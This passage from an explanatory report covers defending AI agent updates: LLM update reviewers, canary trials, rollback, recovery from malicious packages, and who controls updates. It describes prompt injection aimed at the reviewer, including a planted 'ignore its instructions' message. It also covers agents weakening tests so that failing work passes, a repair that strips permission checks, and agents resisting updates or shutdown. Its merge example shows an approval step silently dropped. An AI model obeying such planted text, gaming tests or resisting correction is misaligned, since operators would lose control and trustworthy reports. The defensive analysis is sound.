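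Montaruli and colleagues built a program that repeatedly rewrote malicious packages without changing what they did, for example by encoding web addresses or calling the same function in an unusual way. The altered packages evaded several detectors 87.42% of the time. Training their own detector on such packages made it 2.5 times as robust. In a trial on new PyPI uploads, the retrained version found six more obfuscated malicious packages but missed two plain ones that the original had caught. These detectors used fixed rules or conventional machine learning, so the evasion rate may not apply to language models.

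Language-model scanners also have trouble with large files. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested scanners on 512 large files, and the scanners analysed only 69.1% to 85.7% of them. In June 2026, attackers hid malware in the npm package `ai-sdk-ollama` as a list of 1.3 million numbers, in a 4.5-megabyte file that was too large for many models to process at once. The CASHEWS program decodes and shortens such files before passing them to a model. It raised coverage to at least 98.8% and cut the share of malware missed by up to 18.6 percentage points. Several of the researchers work for Socket, which sells package scanning, so they have an interest in the approach.

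An attacker can also address the reviewer. Wyss and colleagues planted a message telling the model to ignore its instructions and report the update as harmless. Every model they tested treated the message as a sign of malice. This is encouraging, but the message was crude. A comment that describes a data leak as anonymous error reporting contains no instructions and might be more persuasive. Software can delete the comments from ordinary code before the review, but it can't delete the text of skills and tool descriptions, because that text is what the agent will follow.

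Attackers could also flood the reviewer with false alarms. Wyss and colleagues found that an obfuscated command that only prints "Hello, World!" made every model flag an update. An attacker could publish many such updates to keep human reviewers busy while a real attack goes through.

### Limiting what a fooled reviewer can do

Some attacks on the reviewer will succeed, so it should have no credentials and no write access to the installation. It needs only copies of the two versions and a way to return a verdict with reasons. Cline's issue-sorting agent was dangerous because it could run commands while reading text from strangers. With access this limited, an attacker who fools the reviewer can cause only a wrong verdict.

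Whether to give the reviewer web access is a harder choice. CHASE downloads suspicious files and runs pieces of code in a sandbox, which helps it uncover malware that arrives in stages. But an attacker's server could recognise the reviewer and send it a harmless file. The reviewer should do any such investigation in a separate sandbox, and a clean download shouldn't count as proof that the change is safe.

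Ordinary code should check the riskiest changes against fixed rules, because text in a package cannot change how that code applies them. One rule could hold every update that adds a new install script. Guo and colleagues found install scripts in 81.6% of malicious versions, and cite an earlier finding that only 2.2% of npm packages have them. Attackers can move their code elsewhere, and have more reason to now that npm 12 blocks these scripts by default, but the rule would still cause few delays.

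For an update like `notes-search` 1.5, a reasonable set of rules would be:

- Reject the update if the package contains executable code that the source and the normal build process can't explain.
- Hold any new install script or permission until a person approves it.
- Pin new dependencies to exact versions and review them too.
- Hold the update if the reviewer times out or can't read a file.
- Show a person the old and new instructions side by side.

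The model can review what passes these rules and send uncertain cases to a person. Security teams already use similar arrangements. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described a system in which a model either marks a package as malware or passes it to a human researcher. The system found more than 600 malicious packages in March 2025, on average five minutes after publication. The defence company Helsing explains in *AI-assisted vetting of software packages* that it starts with a small, cheap model and investigates further only if that model finds something. Toda and Mori recommend running fast scanners first, then using CHASE on suspicious packages, and leaving the final decision to human experts.

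Letting the model reject updates on its own is safer than letting it override the rules. A wrong rejection usually causes a delay, while a wrong approval can give an attacker control of the agent. But rejecting an urgent security fix leaves the agent exposed, so a person should review those rejections first. The rules would reject `notes-search` 1.5 without a person or a model, because the extra function in its published file breaks the first rule.

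## Testing a new version before it takes over

An update that passes review can still crash on the operator's own data, or start normally and then misbehave. The safest way to catch these problems is to run the update first where it can do little damage, in a trial that developers call a canary. The trial can use a copy of one installation, or a small share of many installations that get the new version before the rest.

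### OpenClaw's trial on copied data

OpenClaw tests a new version while the old one keeps working. The current documentation, which mentions version 2026.10.1, describes roughly this sequence for releases that support it (OpenClaw):

1. The updater installs or builds the new version in a private folder.
2. It copies the configuration, databases and plugins to a temporary folder.
3. The new version checks the copied configuration and plugins and rehearses its migrations, which convert stored data to the format it needs.
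4. The new version starts as a test service that only programs on the same machine can reach. Messaging channels, scheduled jobs and automatic updates are off.
5. The test service must report that it has started and then that it is ready.
6. Only then does the updater stop the old version and switch.

If a migration fails halfway on live data, both the old and new versions of the agent may be unable to read the result. If it fails on a copy, the updater can delete the copy. Turning off the agent's messaging channels during the test also prevents both versions from answering the same message.

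Updaters from early September 2026 limited the whole rehearsal to five minutes, and machines that couldn't finish in time had to be updated manually. Newer updaters allow more time for larger databases and plugins. Each recognised startup milestone renews the time limit, up to a total of four times the original limit.

The trial shows that the new version can start with this operator's data. Neither the trial nor the checks after the switch call a model, so a version whose agent fails every task could pass. OpenClaw leaves out model calls so that installations without working model credentials can still update and a model provider's outage can't delay a security fix.

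After the switch, the updater checks that the service is healthy and reports the expected version and build. If a messaging channel has stopped working, the updater usually records only a warning. An operator who supervises the agent through that channel could therefore lose contact with the agent even though the update counts as successful.

The new version may also go live with plugin versions it was never tested with. The test service runs with copies of the currently installed plugins, and the updater downloads new plugin versions later, while the real service is stopped.

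OpenClaw's *Updating* explains that the new version's own code determines whether the configuration, database format and plugins are acceptable. This lets developers correct a check that wrongly rejects good updates without waiting for users to install a new updater first. But a bug in the new version's checks can let that version through when it should be rejected. The installed updater still controls the switch to the new version.

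This testing provides little protection against malicious code. The updater starts the test service with an option called `--update-canary`, so a malicious release could detect the test from that option. The documentation describes separate data and a local port for the test service, but not a sandbox that would stop the new code from reading the user's other files.

### NanoClaw's test suite

NanoClaw runs the project's full tests in its separate working folder before the user confirms the switch. These tests can cover much more than startup. The updater copies in the latest code for the installed messaging channels before the tests run, so they test the new program and the new channel code together.

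However, the procedure on Tessl doesn't start a trial copy with the user's data. Migrations run after the switch, with the service stopped and a snapshot of the old data kept as a backup. A migration that fails only on one user's unusual database would fail during the trial in OpenClaw, but during downtime in NanoClaw.

Part of the program may also go live with little testing. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, and it builds or downloads the new container image only when it switches to the new version. Before the switch, it checks the container's dependencies and code types only if the program Bun is available.

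If a test fails, the coding agent may fix the problem in the separate folder, commit the fix and run the tests again. The tests are in the same folder, so the agent could weaken a test instead of fixing the code, and the next run would look just as successful. The user sees a list of changed files before confirming, but would have to notice that it includes a test file. It would be safer to run the tests from a copy that the agent can't edit, and to ask for separate approval if a test needs to change.

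### When a model repairs the new version

OpenClaw used to let a model repair a new version that failed its trial, according to an earlier copy of its documentation (OpenClaw). The operator's configured model worked on the disposable copies of the data and configuration, and could also change the new version. After each attempt, the updater reran the failed check. It then validated any remaining changes to the new version separately, and switched only if they passed. If a repair required changing the real configuration, the updater listed the settings and left the change to the operator.

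Ordinary code, with no model involved, ran the final checks. It confirmed that the service was running, was reporting the right version and was answering health requests. A repair couldn't pass just because the model that made it reported success.

A new version can pass its checks and still be unsafe. For example, if it crashes while reading the operator's permission rules, a model could fix the crash by removing the code that reads them. The service would then start, report the right version and pass every health check, but the agent would run without its restrictions.

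A repair also creates a version that nobody else has. The publisher's signature no longer covers the changed files, and successful trials on other machines are weaker evidence about the repaired version. A malicious release could be designed to fail and put instructions for the repairing model in its error message. The final checks could not undo anything the model had already done in response.

OpenClaw has since removed this phase. If a new version fails its trial, the updater now discards it and the old version keeps running. A model can help only after the failed update has ended.

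According to OpenClaw's *Update repair and recovery*, if an update that a person started from a terminal fails, OpenClaw opens the first coding agent it finds, trying Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi in that order, and gives it the failure report. The agent keeps its usual sandbox and approval settings. Even if it repairs the installation, the update still counts as failed, so that a script that started the update doesn't treat a repaired failure as a normal success.

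This design is a better way to decide what goes live, because a model no longer edits a release as it goes through the checks. It doesn't protect against malicious error messages. The coding agent works on the real installation, so the damage that an instruction planted in an error message could do depends on the agent's permissions.

### How many trial installations it takes

A trial on one machine gives little evidence about faults that appear only on other machines. Publishers with many users can therefore send a new version to a few installations first, and to the rest only if it works well there.

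If a fault affects a fraction *p* of installations, a randomly chosen one escapes it with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* trial installations escape it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Rarer faults need much larger trials:

| Share of installations affected | Trial size for a 95% chance of a failure | Failures if 100,000 installations update |
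|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 |

The required number is about 3 divided by *p*. A small project can't run the larger trials, so it will find its rarest faults only after general release.

The formula assumes that the trial installations are a random sample, but beta volunteers are not. If none of them uses an old Linux system, a fault that affects only those systems won't appear in the trial, however many volunteers there are.

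It also assumes that people can recognise a failure as new. Suppose 2% of updates already fail for unrelated reasons, such as full disks, which is about six failures among 300 installations. A new fault affecting another 1% would raise the expected number to nine, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The publisher would need about 1,400 installations to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

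A trial can find only failures that happen before it ends. If a memory leak affects 1% of installations and takes an average of three days to cause a crash, a one-day trial on 300 installations has a 57% chance of revealing at least one crash, and a one-week trial has a 93% chance, assuming that crash times follow an exponential distribution. If malicious code uses a timer set for three days, a one-day trial will never catch it, however many installations it includes.

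**Code that detects a test** is worse still, because *p* is zero in the trial and can be 100% everywhere else. Kan and colleagues' sandbox-aware tool behaved this way. Trials on real users' machines are harder to detect than a special test service, but an attacker can still choose victims by company name or network address. Staged rollout therefore mainly protects against honest mistakes. It also helps against an attacker who targets everyone at once, though the trial users are still harmed.

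OpenClaw's stable channel spreads automatic updates over time, but its documented schedule doesn't wait for results from the first installations (OpenClaw). A full staged rollout stops by default until those results are good. OpenClaw's June example configuration spreads updates over 12 hours. If 10,000 installations updated evenly over that period, 300 would have the new version after 22 minutes, which is enough to reveal many common faults. But if the maintainers took three hours to hear about a fault and withdraw the release, a quarter of the installations would already have updated.

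### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a file that crashed Windows computers and caused a worldwide outage. The file went out at 04:09 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024). It took ten days for about 99% of the company's Windows sensors, the programs that monitor customers' machines, to come back online.

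The file contained rules for detecting attacks, which CrowdStrike treats as configuration data. The company sends out these rules separately from new sensor versions so that it can respond quickly to new threats. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, citing the company's preliminary findings, reports that the rules had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates.

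CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. A type of rule introduced in February 2024 had 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. As long as the rules accepted anything in the 21st field, the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the July rules specified a value for that field, so the sensor tried to read it, went past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

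Several layers of testing had missed the mismatch:

- The 12 automated test cases for the new rule type all accepted anything in the 21st field.
- A stress test used a rule that matched every possible value.
- The program that validated new rules assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 values.
- Four earlier releases of the same file, in March and April, worked normally (CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024)).

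Those four releases reached real customers and so provided far more experience than most trials do, but none of them used the faulty part of the program. In the formula, *p* was zero for every earlier file, however many machines received it.

For the July file, the chance of a crash, *p*, was probably close to 100% on the machines that received it, because they crashed at the next routine message between Windows programs. Even if only 90% of machines had crashed, a trial on three would have shown at least one crash 99.9% of the time. Testing the file for a few minutes on a handful of computers would probably have prevented the outage, and would barely have slowed the fast release that CrowdStrike wanted.

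CrowdStrike's build now checks that the numbers of fields match, and the sensor no longer reads past the end of its data. Automated tests try a specific value in every field, and the company tests each new rule instead of only the first of its type. New rules go to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with monitoring before each step. Customers can also choose where and when they receive the rules.

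The check inside the sensor would have prevented this crash, but the staged rollout is the most valuable change because it can also limit the damage from faults that nobody has thought to test for. The company itself reported these repairs, although it also hired two outside firms to review the code and the release process.

Agents have equivalents of these rule files. A new skill, tool description or permission list can change what an agent does without a new version of the program, and it may skip the program's trial. OpenClaw, for example, uses an edited skill file on the agent's next turn. Test results also go out of date when rule files or plugins change. Microsoft's certification tests ran each new CrowdStrike sensor with the rule files current that day, and OpenClaw's trial uses the plugins installed before the update.

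### What an agent's tests should cover

Starting up is a low bar for an agent, since most of the harm it can do comes later. A more useful trial would give the old and new versions the same tasks, with fake credentials and test accounts, and compare what they do:

| What to test | Example | Hold the update if |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Request an action that the user's rules say needs approval | The action runs without a prompt |
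| Refusals | Ask for a summary of a bug report that tells the agent to upload a fake key | The agent sends the key anywhere |
| Network contacts | Record every address that the agent and its tools contact | An address appears that the changelog doesn't explain |
| Ordinary tasks | Create a repository, specifying only its name | It is public in one version and private in the other |

Each of these tests could have caught a change or weakness described earlier. The permission test would reveal the missing prompts for Claude Code's "mods", and a planted instruction would have exposed the weakness in Cline's issue-sorting agent. A record of network contacts would have shown the malicious `agent-framework` releases sending data to an unfamiliar service. The repository task would have revealed the changed default in GitHub's MCP server.

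Experiments from 2026 suggest that behaviour needs testing even when an update doesn't change the model. In the tests by Bagmar and Saraf and by Kan and colleagues, an attack failed against a model in one harness but usually succeeded against the same model in another. These studies compared different products and didn't measure how well regression tests catch bad updates. But if switching harnesses can make that much difference, updating one could plausibly change the results too.

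The tests should check the effects of the agent's actions rather than rely on its account of them, which was false in NVIDIA's demonstration with Codex. Ordinary code can check whether a file changed, which address received data or whether a prompt appeared. A model may be useful for judging the quality of a written answer, but it shouldn't be able to overrule those checks.

Because a model can respond differently each time, each test should be run more than once. The detection formula applies here too, with *n* as the number of runs. If an agent obeys a planted instruction 1% of the time, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it do so. Small changes between versions are also hard to distinguish from chance. If the old version obeys the instruction in 2 of 100 runs and the new one in 7, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 8% of the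 time. Repeating the test before rejecting the update would be sensible, unless the failure is so serious that 7 in 100 is unacceptable anyway.

Running hundreds of tests for every small release would be expensive. An operator could run the permission and network tests every time, because ordinary code can perform much of that testing, and save the long test series for updates that change the model, the prompts or the rules for approving actions.

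Some tests should also run between updates, because a hosted model can change without one, as Sharma and colleagues saw with Claude Code. If a fixed task starts to fail when nothing on the machine has changed, the model or a remote tool is the first thing to check.

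## Undoing an update

A new version can pass its trial and still fail once it takes over. Going back then means restoring the old program and the agent's state (its memory, databases, configuration and credentials), and dealing with whatever the agent has done in the outside world since the switch. The old program is usually easy to restore because updaters keep a copy or can download it again. State is harder to restore, and some outside effects can't be undone.

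### When OpenClaw goes back automatically

OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery* describes what happens if a new version fails its checks just after the switch. The updater returns to the old version only if:

- it still has the old package, which it verified before the update
- nobody has edited the configuration since the new version migrated it
- the existing databases have the same format number as before, and the old version can read any new ones

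It then restores the old program and the exact old configuration, restarts the service and checks it again. It leaves the databases as they are. Because their format is unchanged, the old version should read whatever the new one wrote, and no data is lost. This relies on the developers raising the format number whenever they change the format. If they forget, the format check will pass and the old version may misread the data.

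If the format number has changed, the updater reports `state-migrated-no-rollback` and leaves the migrated data in place. According to OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*, an OpenClaw version won't open a database newer than itself, so restoring only the program would leave the agent unable to start. Restoring an old copy of the database as well would erase everything the new version had saved.

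OpenClaw copies the databases before migrating them. It restores these copies automatically only if the new version never started and nothing has written to the databases since the copies were made. The migration's own writes count, so once a migration has changed anything, a person has to restore the copies by hand.

Refusing to roll back protects the data, but it can leave the operator with a broken agent. Redpanda, a data-streaming system, avoids this by letting operators install a new program without changing the data format. As Redpanda's *Defer Upgrade Finalization* explains, the new program writes nothing that would prevent a downgrade until the operator finalises the upgrade. New features stay off until then. Agent developers could do something similar by first releasing a version that reads both formats but writes the old one, and changing the format in a later release.

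### NanoClaw's snapshot

NanoClaw restores state together with the code. Before it switches versions, it stops the service and the running agents, then copies its settings file and three data folders. If the new version fails to build or fails its health check, NanoClaw restores the old code and this snapshot, then restarts the old service and checks it (Tessl). This loses little data because the service is stopped for nearly all of the time between the snapshot and the restore.

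The user can also roll back later, as long as the snapshot exists. NanoClaw's instructions are to keep the newest snapshot until the next update completes. A late rollback loses more, because it replaces the agent's current state with its state at the time of the update.

The snapshot leaves out some things the agent can change, including files elsewhere on the machine and OneCLI, a separate component that some NanoClaw updates move to a new version. For OneCLI, the coding agent records a rollback instruction that somebody has to carry out.

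OpenClaw's full backups, which the operator has to make separately, leave out the program itself and the plugins' dependencies. OpenClaw calls restoring one "time travel" and warns about some of the results. WhatsApp may need relinking, because its credentials change as it runs and the restored ones may no longer match. Restoring also brings back old approvals and old records of which messages the agent has delivered.

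A backup also has to be consistent. If an operator restores yesterday's shared database but keeps today's database for one agent, the two may contradict each other. Even copying a single database can go wrong while the agent is running, because OpenClaw uses the database software SQLite, and recent changes may still be in a second file.

### An update at noon

Suppose an agent updates from version 1.4 to 1.5 at noon, and the update converts its memory to a new format. Over the next hour the agent saves 12 notes and sends three messages to customers, one of which quotes the wrong price. At one o'clock it starts crashing.

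OpenClaw's automatic rollback is no longer available, because the update passed its checks at noon. The updater has normally deleted the old package and its restorable database copies by then too. The operator has these options:

| Method | Program afterwards | Notes from before noon | The 12 new notes | Record of the three messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstall 1.4 only | 1.4, but it can't open its memory | On disk, but unreadable to 1.4 | On disk, but unreadable to 1.4 | On disk, but unreadable to 1.4 |
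| Ask OpenClaw's updater for 1.4 | 1.5, because the updater refuses | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Restore NanoClaw's snapshot, or an OpenClaw backup made just before noon, with 1.4 | 1.4, working | Recovered | Lost, unless someone saves and transfers them | Lost |
| Wait for a corrected 1.5.1 | 1.5.1, once it exists | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Return to 1.4 after a delayed format change, as in Redpanda | 1.4, working | Kept | Kept | Kept |

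None of these methods recalls a sent message, so the customer with the wrong price needs a correction. Restoring the snapshot also removes the agent's record of the messages, so the agent may send all three again.

An operator who chooses the snapshot should therefore stop the agent and save its one o'clock state first. The messaging service's history will show what the agent has sent since noon, and the operator can add that to the restored memory before restarting. If automatic updates are on, the operator also has to turn them off, or OpenClaw may install 1.5 again. The operator needs to turn them back on later, or the agent will miss the correction.

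### Effects outside the installation

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a restored agent repeats a payment. They connected Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, to a simulated bank. After the agent made a payment, they restored it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. It paid again in all ten trials, whereas ten trials without a restore produced no duplicate payments. The bank was designed to reject a repeated transfer with the same reference number, but the model made up a new number each time.

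The experiment was small, but a stronger model could easily make the same mistake, since a restored agent has no memory of having paid and would have to think to check the bank's records first. As a simple precaution, ordinary code can compute the reference from the invoice number, so that it stays the same after a restore. Zheng and colleagues propose a more general defence that logs irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second model compares each new action with the log and either returns the recorded result or blocks the action. They haven't built it yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge whether two actions are the same.

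Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let it reuse a single-use approval. In one scenario, an employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, rewinds the agent after the deletion, and uses the same approval to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts at reuse succeeded against a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine, but a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected them.

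A rollback can also make the results of security checks wrong. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the files and records that they are clean. If a rollback brings back the infected files but leaves that record in place, the agent may release the malware as verified software. They demonstrated this way of bypassing malware checks on Hermes, an agent that rolls back project files but only the latest turn of the conversation. An agent should therefore repeat its checks on the restored files after any rollback.

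Saving more of a machine's state can help undo changes on that machine, but even a full snapshot doesn't include outside systems such as a bank's records or a customer's inbox. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that restores both files and running programs, because restoring files alone leaves the programs out of step with them. Wu and colleagues still found recovery failures across five systems that save different amounts of state, testing each on 347 benchmark tasks.

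How much can be undone depends on the tools an agent has. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They rated 333 as changing nothing, and 115 of the other 203 (57%) as irreversible. These are draft ratings. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI and left only 75 unchanged, rating most of the rest as harder to undo than before. The percentage is therefore very uncertain, but irreversible tools are probably not rare.

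Even a file edit on the agent's own machine can be difficult to undo if somebody else has worked on the file since. Waghmare and Sufi compared ways of removing an agent's edit after a later edit by another person:

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole old file | Erased the person's work in 4 of 4 cases | Erased the person's work in 4 of 4 cases |
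| Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Merge | Removed the agent's edit and kept the person's in 4 of 4 cases | Left the file alone |

The four cases differed only in their characters and line endings, so they demonstrate what can happen, not how often it does. They also show why "the file is back to how it was" is a poor test of recovery. OpenClaw's rule about edited configuration resembles the second row. In the noon example, merging the 12 new notes into the restored memory would be better than losing them or staying on 1.5, but it requires a program that can convert them back to the old format.

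Some actions can't be reversed but can be offset, for example by sending a correction. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs an agent's tool calls and runs an offsetting action for each one if something goes wrong. If it can't find an offsetting action, it treats the call as having had no side effects. This default is dangerous because the call may be one that can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats unknown tools as irreversible, which causes more interruptions but is much safer.

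### Deliberate downgrades and rollback attacks

An operator who returns to version 1.4 because 1.5 crashes installs the same old file that an attacker would use in a rollback attack. A version floor, such as Claude Code's required minimum version, blocks both the operator and the attacker if it is set to 1.5. Without a floor, the updater needs another way to tell a legitimate downgrade from an attack, and OpenClaw's skippable confirmation prompt is a weak safeguard.

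The publisher can resolve this with newly signed metadata, because TUF's version numbers apply to the signed lists, not the programs in them. Suppose list 12 named version 1.4 of a program and list 13 named version 1.5. If 1.5 is faulty, the publisher signs list 14, which names 1.4 again, along with a new snapshot and timestamp. Installations accept list 14 because it is newer than list 13. An attacker without the keys can only replay list 12, which installations reject as old even though it names the same version of the program.

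This works only if the updater doesn't also compare the program's own version numbers. If it does, the publisher can release the old code again under a higher number, such as 1.5.1, which also satisfies a version floor. With either method, the old code must be able to read the new memory format.

Both methods leave the decision to the publisher, and an operator whose agent is crashing may not be able to wait. A limited local rollback is a reasonable compromise. Flatcar, a version of Linux for servers, keeps the previously installed version and returns to it automatically if the new one doesn't keep running for about two minutes. It offers no way to pick any other old version (Flatcar), so an attacker can't use the rollback to bring back a flaw from years ago.

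Even a one-step rollback can restore a flaw that the update fixed. If an attacker can crash version 1.5 during its checks, the updater will bring back version 1.4 with the flaw. An updater should alert the operator when it rolls back a security fix, and the operator may need to disconnect the vulnerable part until a working fix arrives.

### When the update was malicious

After a malicious update, restoring the old program undoes very little of the damage. The attacker keeps any credentials the malware stole, and the malware may have placed copies of itself outside the package.

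Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) found that Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm spread by the malicious TanStack releases, copied itself into project folders and added a start-up hook to Claude Code's settings there. The worm then ran again whenever a developer used Claude Code in that project. A second entry started it when someone opened the folder in VS Code. Akamai found that both the hook and the VS Code entry survive uninstalling the npm package.

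The malware also made it dangerous to revoke stolen credentials too early. It left a background program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the program deleted the user's home folder. Snyk therefore tells victims to disable this program before revoking any credentials.

A sensible order of recovery is:

1. Isolate the machine by shutting it down or disconnecting it. Stop other agents that share its credentials or project folders.
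2. Rebuild it from a clean image, with package versions from before the attack.
3. Revoke every credential the old machine could reach, working from a clean machine, and issue new ones.
4. Inspect the agent's memory, instructions and settings before restoring them.

Shutting the machine down also stops the background program, as long as nobody boots it from the same disk again. Investigators can read the disk from another computer. Nobody should ask a coding agent on the infected machine to clean it up, because opening the project could restart the malware.

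Snyk gives instructions for removing the known hooks, but these remove only what analysts have found. UNU's *When trust becomes a weapon*, about the malicious axios releases of March 2026, advises against trying to clean affected systems. This advice is safer for an agent's machine, because the attacker could have run any command the agent could.

Steps 2 and 3 can overlap. If rebuilding will take a day, the operator should revoke the credentials from another clean machine as soon as the infected one is off, because the attacker can use them from anywhere. The new credentials should go only to the rebuilt machine. Snyk's list sensibly puts publishing credentials first, and it includes any secrets in Claude Code's session histories, which the malware searched for.

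The break-in at Grafana Labs shows why it is better to revoke every credential than only those that seem stolen. The malware ran on the company's build machines on May 11, and the company replaced the credentials it believed were affected, but missed one. Sixty hours later an attacker used that credential to make a first malicious commit, then copied the company's repositories and demanded a ransom. After confirming the break-in on May 16, the company suspended all its GitHub applications, not just the ones known to be affected. It took about 30 hours to replace or suspend the last credential the attacker might have reached.

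For an agent, the fourth step matters as much as the others. The Claude Code hook was in the project folder, so copying that folder to a rebuilt machine could bring the malware back. Snyk also found that the worm added a malicious workflow to every repository it could access, so even a fresh download of a project needs checking. The operator should compare hooks, skills, `AGENTS.md` files, MCP servers, scheduled jobs and saved approvals with a copy from before the attack, and remove anything that nobody can explain.

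Memory is harder to check because it is ordinary text, so a planted note such as "always install the newest build tools from this address" could look like something the agent learned. The safest choice is to restore memory from before the attack and add back later notes only after a person has read them. This loses more than recovering from an accidental fault, when the newest notes can be kept because nobody has reason to distrust them.

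## Who decides what a deployed agent runs

A fix or a rollback helps only if someone has the power to install it. Updates are one of the main ways to correct a deployed agent's behaviour, since most operators can't retrain the model and don't want to rewrite the harness. Whoever can approve, block or impose updates therefore has much of the practical control over the agent.

### Correction as well as shutdown

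Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it. According to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, such a system must at least:

- tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably assist them
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them
- preserve people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates other agents

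This definition covers updates as well as off switches. An agent that blocks its own updater is resisting alteration. An agent that notices updates have stopped arriving should tell someone. If an agent writes part of its next version, that version must still accept corrections. Nayebi (2026) likewise describes the aim as a system that people can still correct, shut down or modify if it goes wrong.

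Soares and colleagues mostly study shutdown, as a simple case of correction. In their model, an agent acts to maximise a score, and its programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it running. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps running and 2 points for shutting down when asked, and the chance of a press is 50%. Its expected score is 6. If it can spend one point to reduce the chance of a press to 10%, its expected score becomes

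0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3

so it interferes with the button. Raising the reward for shutting down to 20 points creates the opposite problem. Leaving the button alone is then worth 15 points, but spending one point to raise the chance of a press to 90% is worth 18.9, so the agent tries to get itself shut down.

If both outcomes are worth 10 points to an agent, it gains nothing from either kind of interference, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues found no scheme that met all their requirements.

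The same reasoning applies to an update that would change the agent's goals or interrupt its task. Today's agents aren't built as pure score maximisers, so the theoretical model shows why an agent might resist, but not how often one will. Anthropic has reported that its AI models sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Who holds each power

Control over updates consists of several powers, which different parties can hold. The government column in the table below follows two EU laws, the AI Act and the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Some of these government powers don't apply yet or cover only certain products.

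| Power | Developer | Operator | Agent | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Publishes a release | Edits its own copy | Requests an update or writes a change | Requires developers to fix security holes |
| Approve | Signs a release or moves a tag | Confirms each update, or agrees once to automatic ones | Decides how merge conflicts come out | Usually none, since developers assess most products themselves |
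| Postpone | Releases in stages | Sets a cooldown or holds an update | Stays busy, if the updater waits for it | Requires an option for users to postpone |
| Force | Changes a hosted model | Sets a minimum version | Runs the update command, if it has permission | Can order changes, backed by fines |
| Refuse | Doesn't publish the change | Turns updates off | Turns updates off, if it can edit the settings | Can order a system off the market |
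| Undo | Publishes the old code again | Restores the old version, if its data allows | Runs the rollback command, if it has permission | Can order a recall |

An agent needs only the power to propose updates. It usually gets the other powers by accident, because its account can edit the update settings or because the updater waits for it to finish its work. OpenClaw's 15-minute deadline at least stops a busy agent from postponing an automatic update forever.

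Anyone who can postpone an update as many times as they like can effectively refuse it, and undoing an update can bring back a security hole that it fixed. An operator who gives an agent permission to "manage updates" may therefore be giving it more power than intended.

The AI Office, the EU body that supervises many systems built on general-purpose models, can impose the orders, withdrawals and recalls in the table. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act also lets it impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. An order changes the code on a machine only after a developer or operator acts on it.

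### When a channel stops or is captured

If an agent's update channel stops working, the failure may go unnoticed because the agent keeps running normally. But the security risk grows faster than linearly with time, because old vulnerabilities stay unpatched while people find new ones.

Suppose people discover ten holes a year, evenly spread, and attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of exploiting each open hole. After *T* days without updates, the holes have been open for a combined

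(10 / 365) × *T*² / 2

days. Multiplying this by 0.001 gives the expected number of break-ins, *x*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*x*).

| Time without updates | Combined days of exposure | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 1% |
| 6 months | 456 | 37% |
| 1 year | 1,825 | 84% |

The figures are invented, but they show why forgetting to turn updates back on can be harmful even when a short delay is not. An operator should get an alert if an agent hasn't checked for updates successfully for about a week. The alert should come from a separate program, because an agent that has stopped its updates could also stop the alert.

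If an attacker captures the update channel, a bad release reaches every installation that accepts updates, as quickly as a fix would have. The sensible response is to cut off the channel, but that also blocks the fix. Operators therefore need a second way to receive fixes, such as a file they can download on another machine and check against a key they already have. This second route should use different publishing credentials, or the same attacker may control both.

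### A restriction lost in a merge

An update can also weaken human control even when nobody attacks the channel. Suppose an agent has a function that deletes old files. A user has rewritten it to skip a folder of photos and log every deletion. Upstream then changes the original function to ask the owner before it deletes anything, and this change conflicts with the user's.

| Version of the function | Asks the owner first | Skips photos | Keeps a log |
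|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | No |
| User's copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| New upstream version | Yes | No | No |
| Correct merge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the agent produces | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent resolving the conflict is instructed to preserve the user's customisations, as in NanoClaw's procedure. The easiest way to do that is to keep the user's whole function, which removes the approval step.

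All the tests still pass, although the delete function no longer calls the approval prompt. The user's tests check the photos and the log. Upstream's new test checks that the prompt returns "no" when the owner refuses, and it passes because the prompt's code is still in the program.

The user probably won't notice either. Before confirming, they see that the agent resolved a conflict in a file they had customised, which is what they would expect. A summary such as "kept the photo and logging rules" would be accurate without mentioning the missing step. According to the copy of NanoClaw's procedure on Tessl, the agent's final report includes the remaining differences from upstream. The missing step would appear there among all the user's other changes, but the new version would already be running.

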